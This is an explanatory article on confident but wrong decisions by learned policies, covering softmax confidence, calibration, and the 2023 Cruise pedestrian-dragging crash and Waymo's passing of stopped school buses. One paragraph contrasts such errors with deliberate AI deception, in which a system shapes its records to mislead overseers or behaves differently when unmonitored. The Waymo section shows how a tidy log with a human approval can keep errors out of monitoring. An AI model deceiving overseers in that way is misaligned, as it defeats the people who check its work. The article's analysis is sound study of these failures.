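# Confident, Routine-Looking Errors of Learned Policies on Ambiguous or Crowded Inputs

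## What these errors are and how confidence is measured

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a system acquired from examples or experience rather than from a programmer. Learned policies steer driverless taxis, play board games, answer questions and carry out office work on a computer. One kind of failure is hard to notice because the policy's behaviour looks normal. It occurs when the policy applies a familiar response to a situation that only resembles a familiar one.

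Suppose an online shop uses such a policy to answer customers' messages. It learned from two years of correspondence, in which nearly everyone who reported a broken lamp wanted a new one. A customer writes that her lamp arrived with a cracked base, that it gave her a shock when she plugged it in, and that eleven more from the same order are in use at a nursery school. The program sends an apology, orders a replacement, closes the ticket and logs a confidence of 97%. Those steps are right for an ordinary broken lamp, but in this case someone should also have told the customer to unplug the other eleven.

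A *policy*, in the broad sense, is any rule, learned or written, that maps a situation to an action, so a printed emergency procedure is also a policy. The *default response* is the action that was most often right in similar past cases, which here is the replacement lamp. An *ambiguous input* fits two or more situations that call for different actions. An example is "please cancel the second one" from a customer with two orders of two items each. A *crowded input* contains so many items, signals or requests that the decisive one is hard to pick out. The nursery message is a mild case because it mentions the shock and the eleven lamps alongside a complaint that the shop receives every day. A *routine-looking error* is a wrong action whose steps and records look like those of correct work.

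### Wrong, confident and ordinary-looking

In the lamp case the action was wrong, the confidence was high, and the record (the steps and messages, excluding the confidence figure) looked normal. None of these properties implies another. A program might start a refund at 30% confidence, cancel it, start it again and then send the customer someone else's invoice. That action is wrong, but the confidence is low and the record looks abnormal. During a product recall, the same program might correctly refund four hundred buyers in a minute at 99% confidence, even though the log looks like a malfunction. It might also choose between two spare parts at 52% confidence, happen to send the right one, and leave a normal-looking record.

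In robotics, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) make a related distinction between erratic failures, in which the robot's intended movements shift sharply from one moment to the next, and consistent failures, in which the robot acts steadily but gets no nearer to finishing its task. An erratic robot may knock things over, and a bystander can see that something is wrong. The 2026 work's example of a consistent failure is a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Each movement is smooth, so an observer has to watch for longer and know where the object belonged to notice the error. The 2024 paper concedes that the two categories may not be exhaustive. Some consistent failures are also easy to spot, such as a software agent repeating one step forever. A refusal is even easier to spot, because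 the log shows that nothing happened.

These errors differ from deliberate deception, although the two can look the same from outside. A system deceives when it reads a situation correctly, acts against that reading, and shapes its record so that an overseer will believe something false. The lamp program misread the message but otherwise worked as usual, so its accurate log resembles the log of ordinary work. Distinguishing error from deception takes more than a tidy log alone. It requires evidence about the system's internal state, or about whether its behaviour changes when nobody monitors it.

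### Where a confidence figure comes from

The 97% in the shop's log could be any of several quite different numbers. For a neural network that chooses from a fixed list of $K$ options, it is usually the output of a function called the softmax. The network computes one raw score $z_k$ for each option, and the softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

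The policy picks the option with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "replace", "refund" and "call a human" give shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. The 93.6% therefore only compares "replace" with the other listed options. Confidence can be just as high when the input matches every option poorly, and no share goes to the possibility that the right action is missing from the list.

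A program that plays Go or chess typically reports an estimated chance of winning from the current position. It learns to make this estimate from positions and the results of their games, often played against itself, and during play it combines the estimates for positions it reaches by looking ahead. The estimate measures the likely outcome of the whole game and doesn't directly grade the next move. It applies to a new opponent only to the extent that the opponent's games resemble those in training.

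Language models also compute a softmax, over the next fragment of text, but the companies that sell access to them often withhold those values, so researchers ask the model to state its confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 after each four-option multiple-choice question, where 25 means a pure guess. They caution that the stated probability, which is itself generated text, may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt is framed, rather than any underlying uncertainty.

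### Calibration, and how an average can hide a group

Whatever its origin, a confidence figure is useful if it matches a frequency. Of 100 predictions made at 80%, about 80 should turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p,$$

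where $\hat Y$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Finite data never allow a check at every $p$, so one sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

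The networks that Guo and colleagues tested mostly had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer image classifier reached 16.5% on one data set, with confidence well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant $T$ before the softmax, reduced that error to 1.3%. A $T$ above 1 makes the resulting probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 raises the highest one.

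Suppose a policy makes 1,000 decisions, each with 95% confidence. Of these, 900 are ordinary, and the policy gets 882 (98%) of them right. The other 100 are ambiguous, and it gets 68 right. All the decisions fall in one bin and 950 of the 1,000 are right, so the calibration error is zero, even though the policy gets about a third of the ambiguous decisions wrong.

| Group | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
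|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 98% | −3 points |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 68 | 68% | +27 points |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 0 |

The policy reports 95% confidence on all 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, so its average confidence matches its overall accuracy. However, it is slightly underconfident on 900 decisions and far overconfident on the other 100, which contain 32 of the 50 errors. A rule that hands every decision below 90% confidence to a person would catch none of the errors. Temperature scaling, or any other correction that uses only the confidence figure, cannot separate the two groups because every decision has the same confidence.

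Another common measure, the Brier score, does a little better. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. This policy scores 0.0475, while one that reported 98% on the ordinary cases and 68% on the ambiguous ones would score better, at 0.0394. But 0.0475 alone doesn't show where the errors lie. Finding them requires computing accuracy separately for the ambiguous cases, which someone must first have marked.

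The labels used to measure calibration often no longer show which inputs were ambiguous. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial data set with one ambiguous cluster, where 70% of the true labels belong to one class and 30% to another. Majority voting, the usual way of settling disagreement among human labellers, turns every label in that cluster into the first class. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the voted labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels that kept the real 70:30 split. The excess error was in the ambiguous cluster. This problem is harder to detect than the one in the 1,000-decision case, where counting the ambiguous group separately exposes it, because with voted labels even the separate count would look fine.

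### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution* input is unlike anything in the policy's training, such as a photograph of a boot for a network trained only on handwritten digits. An ambiguous input, by contrast, can be familiar. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a digit that falls between a "1" and a "7". Such digits are common, so a large training set will contain many of them, but they are ambiguous because some writers meant 1 and others meant 7.

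In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed the difference between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on ordinary digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones, then presented pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its output across the classes, separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. On the clothing, however, networks with the same training data could give any value from low to high for the same picture. A second measure, the density of training examples around an input in the network's internal representation, separated clothing from digits in a suitably built network but did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can therefore miss an ambiguous one. Conversely, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out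 that high entropy in driving may come from an ambiguous but familiar scene rather than a strange object.

Researchers call the uncertainty about the boot *epistemic* and the uncertainty about the digit *aleatoric*. Adding boots to the training set reduces the epistemic uncertainty. Seeing the rest of the postcode would reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, but training on more digits does little. When Mukhoti and colleagues enlarged the training set, density rose and softmax entropy stayed roughly the same.

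High confidence far from the training data has a mathematical explanation, at least for one large family of networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks whose units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, within each of which its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the differences between scores grow in proportion to the factor, so the top softmax share approaches 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition and covers almost every starting input. It doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits, and it doesn't explain high confidence on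 a digit halfway between 1 and 7.

Confidence on ambiguous inputs can also be high because one interpretation is much more common than the others. If 97 of every 100 messages worded like a broken-lamp complaint call for a replacement, a perfectly calibrated softmax based on that wording assigns replacement a probability of 97%. The other three customers get the same default response with the same confidence, even though it serves them badly. Crowded inputs fall somewhere between ambiguous and unfamiliar ones. Every sentence in the nursery message is of a common kind, but the combination may never have occurred before.

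### What measurements of current models find

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident, as they were in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest models at the time were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three later networks were *under*confident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older design. Corrupting the images lowered accuracy but also lowered calibration error, because confidence rose relative to accuracy and so offset some of the underconfidence. The networks ranked differently on four biomedical data sets, so results on web photographs are weak evidence about X-rays and even weaker evidence about traffic.

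Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that a language model will be just as confident when completely wrong as when right, which now looks too strong as a general claim. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stated clearly higher confidence on answers that were right, and its average confidence was below its accuracy in all four question categories. Its Brier score was 0.103. A guesser who always states 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%. However, on one narrow task about the age of a text's author, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that in five of six frontier models, stated confidence either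 did not help predict correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers.

Difficulty matters as well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 with forecasts of 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Some of the gap is probably a selection effect, because choosing problems by the model's own forecasts favours those whose odds it overestimated. These were also not routine-looking errors in the sense above, because an unproved conjecture stays visibly unproved and the team had the model's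 proofs checked by machine.

Uncertainty scores are least useful on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared six scores and found that they predict errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) took 539 questions with a single correct answer and removed a key detail from each, so that nobody could answer without asking what the questioner meant. The models almost never asked. They picked one reading and answered it, and their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on clear questions they got wrong. One of the scoring methods draws several answers and checks whether they agree, so a model that picks the same reading every time gets a low uncertainty score. The study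 tested GPT-4.1 and four open models of similar age or older. None was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), so the size of the effect in the newest systems is an open question.

Models sometimes recognize that a question is ambiguous but still don't ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) used questions such as "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several unrelated characters share. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, models could often tell, but they rarely mentioned the ambiguity when simply asked to answer. They also became less likely to seek clarification when the researchers supplied retrieved documents with the question, whether or not it was ambiguous.

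## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, ran over her with one wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi's software had classified the frontal impact as a side impact, so it tried to move out of traffic, as its designers had intended after many side impacts.

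Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. It published a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis in a filing with a California regulator, together with a law firm's report on the company's conduct (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines of the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both documents put Cruise in the best possible light.

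### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. When the light changed, both cars accelerated across Market Street. A woman then walked onto the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her to the right. The Nissan's driver later fled.

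The table counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi first touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
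| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### Stay put or pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the car was supposed to behave after a collision. The Collision Detection Subsystem detected the collision and determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. The response depended on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed.

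According to Exponent's analysis, the software registered a probable collision when the sensor readings passed a threshold. It then sorted the other party into one of two types: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and small objects. Anything that wasn't a motor vehicle went into the second type, even if the software couldn't identify it. The software also assigned the impact to the front, rear, left or right of the car and estimated how likely an injury was. In this case it classified the impact as a side collision, so the car made an outermost lane stop, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

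The sorting was so coarse that the software treated an unidentified object the same as a pedestrian. Exponent therefore concludes that the software's trouble recognizing the woman as a pedestrian in the last two seconds did not affect its response. The response depended on the location of the impact, so the design also seems to have allowed the car to drive off after hitting a pedestrian with its side, at least at some levels of severity. Those levels are blacked out.

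After a minor collision with no injuries, pulling over is usually sensible, because a robotaxi that stays in its lane may cause a second collision and hold up an ambulance. Cruise's stranded cars had blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the design. The car could travel up to 100 feet or one full block to find a stopping place. In notes made the morning after the crash, Cruise staff described "a permissible lane pullover" as the design response to a minor collision.

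### A raised leg and a mislabelled lane

To locate the impact, the subsystem used the car's tracking of nearby objects just before contact. That tracking depended on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The woman was lying low and very close to the car, so the lidar could detect only one of her legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it.

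This was an ambiguous input in the previous section's sense. A leg in that position could belong to a person lying under the bumper, which calls for an emergency stop, or to someone at the car's side, in which case the design permitted a pullover. But only the data that this one component used was ambiguous, and the car as a whole had much better evidence. It had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them. Koopman argues that a car that has just lost track of an injured person a few feet away should not move at all without permission from a human.

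Even her position is somewhat disputed. Exponent's video reconstruction places her face down on the road before the robotaxi reached her. Koopman believes she was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood, based on interview notes in which a remote assistant recalled seeing her flung there. The law firm could not verify the notes because the people interviewed had declined to talk or did not reply.

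A second error was needed before the car would move. It had stopped in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb, which already met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. However, the car's semantic map, a stored map that labels lanes and their edges, had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached the required location. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* calls this an error about where the car was, but Exponent's wording attributes it to the map label. With a correct label, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the side-impact classification. Exponent treats the classification as the root cause of the movement and the map as a contributing factor. Koopman responds that map errors are inevitable and that any system of this kind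 has to withstand them.

Another misreading ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and after about four seconds the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the other three. According to Luu, a technology writer whose notes cover the law firm's timeline, the software flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and a wheel was spinning on the woman's leg. This error did less harm than the first because the software was designed to stop the car when it suspected that kind of fault. Exponent calls the stop immediate, although the car took another three seconds to come to rest.

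For some hours the event also looked fairly ordinary in Cruise's own records. Twenty minutes after the crash, the company's incident team labelled it a minor collision, and they did not raise it to the most serious category until 11.31 p.m. By then a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer, who had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved off again, became the first to tell staff across the company. The movement was slow and orderly, like any other pullover. The evidence that something was wrong came from the wheel speeds, the side camera and the street, rather than from the choice of manoeuvre.

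### Which parts were learned

The public evidence does not establish that the whole Cruise system was a learned policy. Exponent describes one learned component, a deep-learning model that predicted how tracked objects would move. Much of its analysis of perception, planning and the collision protocol is redacted. The legible parts of the protocol (a threshold, two types of object, four sides of the car, ranked levels of severity, a prescribed manoeuvre) read like a procedure that engineers wrote by hand, but neither Exponent nor the recall report confirms whether it was. Whether handwritten or learned, the protocol is a policy in the broad sense.

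There is also no public figure for how confident the software was that the impact came from the side. The only sign of its confidence is that the car acted on this classification after standing still for a twentieth of a second. The component known to be learned matters mainly to whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman in the first place.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

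Exponent concluded that the robotaxi's collision with the woman "may not have been avoidable", and listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Fox Business attributed a stronger finding to Exponent, that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between the two. The planning software checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path and found that neither would. It did not account for what might happen if they hit each other.

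Exponent argued from stopping distances and human reaction times that the impact may have been unavoidable. Drivers typically take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from this speed would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. An ordinary driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but the robotaxi hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so that driver would probably have hit her too.

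That is a fair defence of a human driver, but a weaker one of the robotaxi. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. That deadline came about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. She landed in the robotaxi's lane just as the deadline passed, so if the car had waited until then, it would have needed to react instantly. It began braking about half a second after she landed, and Exponent accepts that braking sooner could have made the impact less severe.

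Koopman also examines what the robotaxi did before the crash. While the woman was walking across its lane, the car sped up by 8 mph because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the acceleration a possible breach of California's traffic code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or take other necessary action. A slower car would also have had more room to respond to the crash that followed. Nobody could have predicted exactly where the Nissan would throw her, but a crash in the next lane is a good reason to brake anyway.

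There is no such disagreement about the second half of the accident. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### The minimal risk condition

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, a widely used classification of driving automation. It means a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name overstates the definition, which does not require the risk to be the smallest available. Safety is also outside the document's stated scope.

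At 1.78 seconds the robotaxi was stopped, and any further movement was more dangerous for the woman underneath than staying in place. It then moved to a position that its rules rated as better. Those rules took account of the traffic around the car but used no correct information about the person below it. Luu quotes a retired autonomous-vehicle industry executive who complained that companies treat pullover manoeuvres as "magic pixie dust".

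Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. He also proposes that it wait briefly for remote human assistance, which connected within about five seconds in this case. Some cars would then stand in traffic for longer after trivial bumps. He thinks a short wait is justified regardless of public pressure to keep roads clear, and that seems right, since a delay of a few seconds would have done little harm here.

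### What recall 23E-086 repaired

Cruise staff met with federal and state regulators the day after the crash. They did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it, but connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

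In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless vehicles, under recall number 23E-086. The remedy was an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem. According to the recall report, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October with the update, but the report doesn't explain how the update would have kept it from moving.

Cruise could have made that statement true in at least two ways. It could have repaired the classification, so that the software correctly located a person lying in front of the bumper and chose an emergency stop. The car would then still pull over after any impact that the software wrongly placed at the side for some other reason. Or Cruise could have changed the default, so that the car stayed put after hitting anything other than a vehicle, wherever the impact seemed to be. The car would then have stayed still even with the wrong location,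 but more cars would have stopped in traffic. The same component located impacts and chose responses, so its name doesn't reveal which change Cruise made. The report doesn't mention the map. It defines the defect narrowly, as something that could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, which may suggest a narrow repair.

Testing the update on the road would have taken a very long time. Cruise estimated that with the old software, a collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles before this collision, so a fleet could easily drive that far again without an incident whether or not the update worked. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service.

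NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, records that Cruise had since ceased operations and that no version of its software was on public roads. NHTSA had opened the investigation to determine whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, a broader question than the recall addressed. Investigators examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car took evasive action but did not avoid the collision. NHTSA closed the case because of the recall and the company's closure, without ruling on whether the cars had been cautious enough before the collisions.

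## Waymo robotaxis at stopped school buses and dark traffic lights

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms (signs that swing out from the driver's side) were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant, received the wrong answer and drove past the bus.

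*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, draws on video to give the order of events. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no divider. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars going the same way as the bus then overtook the bus. The robotaxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a car while it drives itself. A fourth car passed the bus from the front, one lane over from the robotaxi. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The robotaxi drove on with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in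 total, and there was no crash.

### A stop, a question and a wrong answer

The software correctly stopped for what might be a school bus picking up children and referred the uncertain part of the decision to a human assistant. The assistant's answer was wrong, and the software acted on it although the stop arms had not moved. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't cover what the assistant could see or how much time they had. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

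The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. School buses with their signals off are common, and drivers are allowed to pass them. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or a very short clip could show a bus with no lights on. This is a guess about this case, but it has some support. Waymo later said it had collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that recognizing the signals was a known difficulty.

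The rule for moving off again also looks weak, because a single "No" was enough to set the car in motion. The software could have kept the car still until the stop arms folded back or the bus drove away, which normally happens within a minute or two, and used the assistant's answer only if the bus stayed much longer. A wrong answer would then have had no effect at a real stop, though it could have delayed the car after a false alarm.

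Four human drivers had already passed the bus before the assistant answered. There is no evidence that they influenced the assistant, but a street where traffic is moving past a bus looks ordinary.

### What the log would have shown

Suppose no camera had filmed the bus from outside. The robotaxi's log would have contained about four entries: stopped for a possible school bus, requested help, received the answer that there was no school bus with active signals, continued. A real false alarm, such as a parked bus with its lights off, would produce the same four entries. The person's approval would also make the log of the error look more trustworthy than a log without one.

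In Austin, the outside evidence came from cameras on school buses, and the people who review the footage do not rely on Waymo's logs. The school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), the system automatically sends suspected violations to a contractor, whose staff discard the doubtful ones. The district's police then review the remaining clips and mail the vehicle's registered owner a citation for each one they decide shows a violation.

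Waymo's own monitoring can find some of these events, including one on 22 September 2025, when a car passed a bus but no citation followed. In October, its engineers were already studying a rise in such passes. Those counts presumably depend on the software having recorded an extended stop arm. The record for 12 January also included a person's answer that there was no active school bus, so monitoring that relied on that answer would have skipped the event. A person replaying the car's video might have spotted the mistake, but nothing in the log indicated a need to replay it.

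School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, also mentions the assistant's answer alongside a Senate investigation that raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

### The December recall repaired a different fault

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. In November the Austin school district wrote to Waymo to report 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

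Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this fault before 20 August, when Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had this version by mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined, while the car was yielding to a school bus, that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path.

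Getting out of a bus's way is a sensible default, because a city bus standing still with a robotaxi in front of it is often waiting for the robotaxi to move. A school bus with its lights flashing, however, is waiting for children. The software had already responded to the lights and stop arm, which distinguish the two situations, by stopping or starting to stop, but it then gave priority to getting out of the bus's way. As with the Cruise car's pullover, a rule meant to keep the road clear set a stationary car in motion. Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new prediction method is a learned model.

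Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin school district's buses, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, although some did not stop at all. Stopping, looking and then moving off looks routine because it is what the law requires at a stop sign.

The repair changed the cars' priorities so that they would stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, rather than move to clear the way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, together with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. In late November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether there was a fix and whether the company planned to file a recall for it. The recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, came three weeks after the installation finished and only put on record an update that every car already had. The repair's effect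 should therefore be measured from 17 November, not from the recall date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
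| 11, 13 and 19 December | Waymo cars pass school buses in Austin |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more passes in Austin |
| 25 March | Another pass in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query |

The fault described in the recall filing probably does not explain every case. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. By 1 December the Austin district alone had counted 20, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so at least eight fell outside Waymo's list. The Atlanta schools counted nine passes from May 2025 to January 2026, as Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. If any of those happened in May, they came before the faulty release. The event of 12 January doesn't match the filing either, because it involved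 uncertainty about whether the bus's signals were active. Once the software accepted "No" as the answer, a rule for buses with active signals would not apply.

### Incidents after the repair, and NHTSA's query

In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two robotaxis. Two or three more violations followed, which Hafezizadeh called "the unfortunate part". These are weak evidence that the session failed, because Waymo described it as data collection, and engineers need time to turn data into new software. On 19 December a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos the district's cameras had recorded by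 then. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused.

The NTSB added the 25 March incident to its investigation, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarizes the filing, in which NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of them after 17 November 2025. The agency will now assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query can end with a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening it is not a finding that the repair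 failed.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on cameras and police, and schools close for the summer. But Austin's buses have cameras, so several months of school without a citation there would be decent evidence that Waymo's later software was better. This would not show that the November repair was enough, because Waymo received citations between November and March.

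NHTSA's "majority" is also compatible with a lower incident rate after the repair. If a fleet illegally passed 12 buses in the three months before a repair and 18 in the twelve months after it, 60% of the incidents came after the repair, but the monthly rate fell from 4 to 1.5. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile fell further. The real totals are confidential, so only NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual rates.

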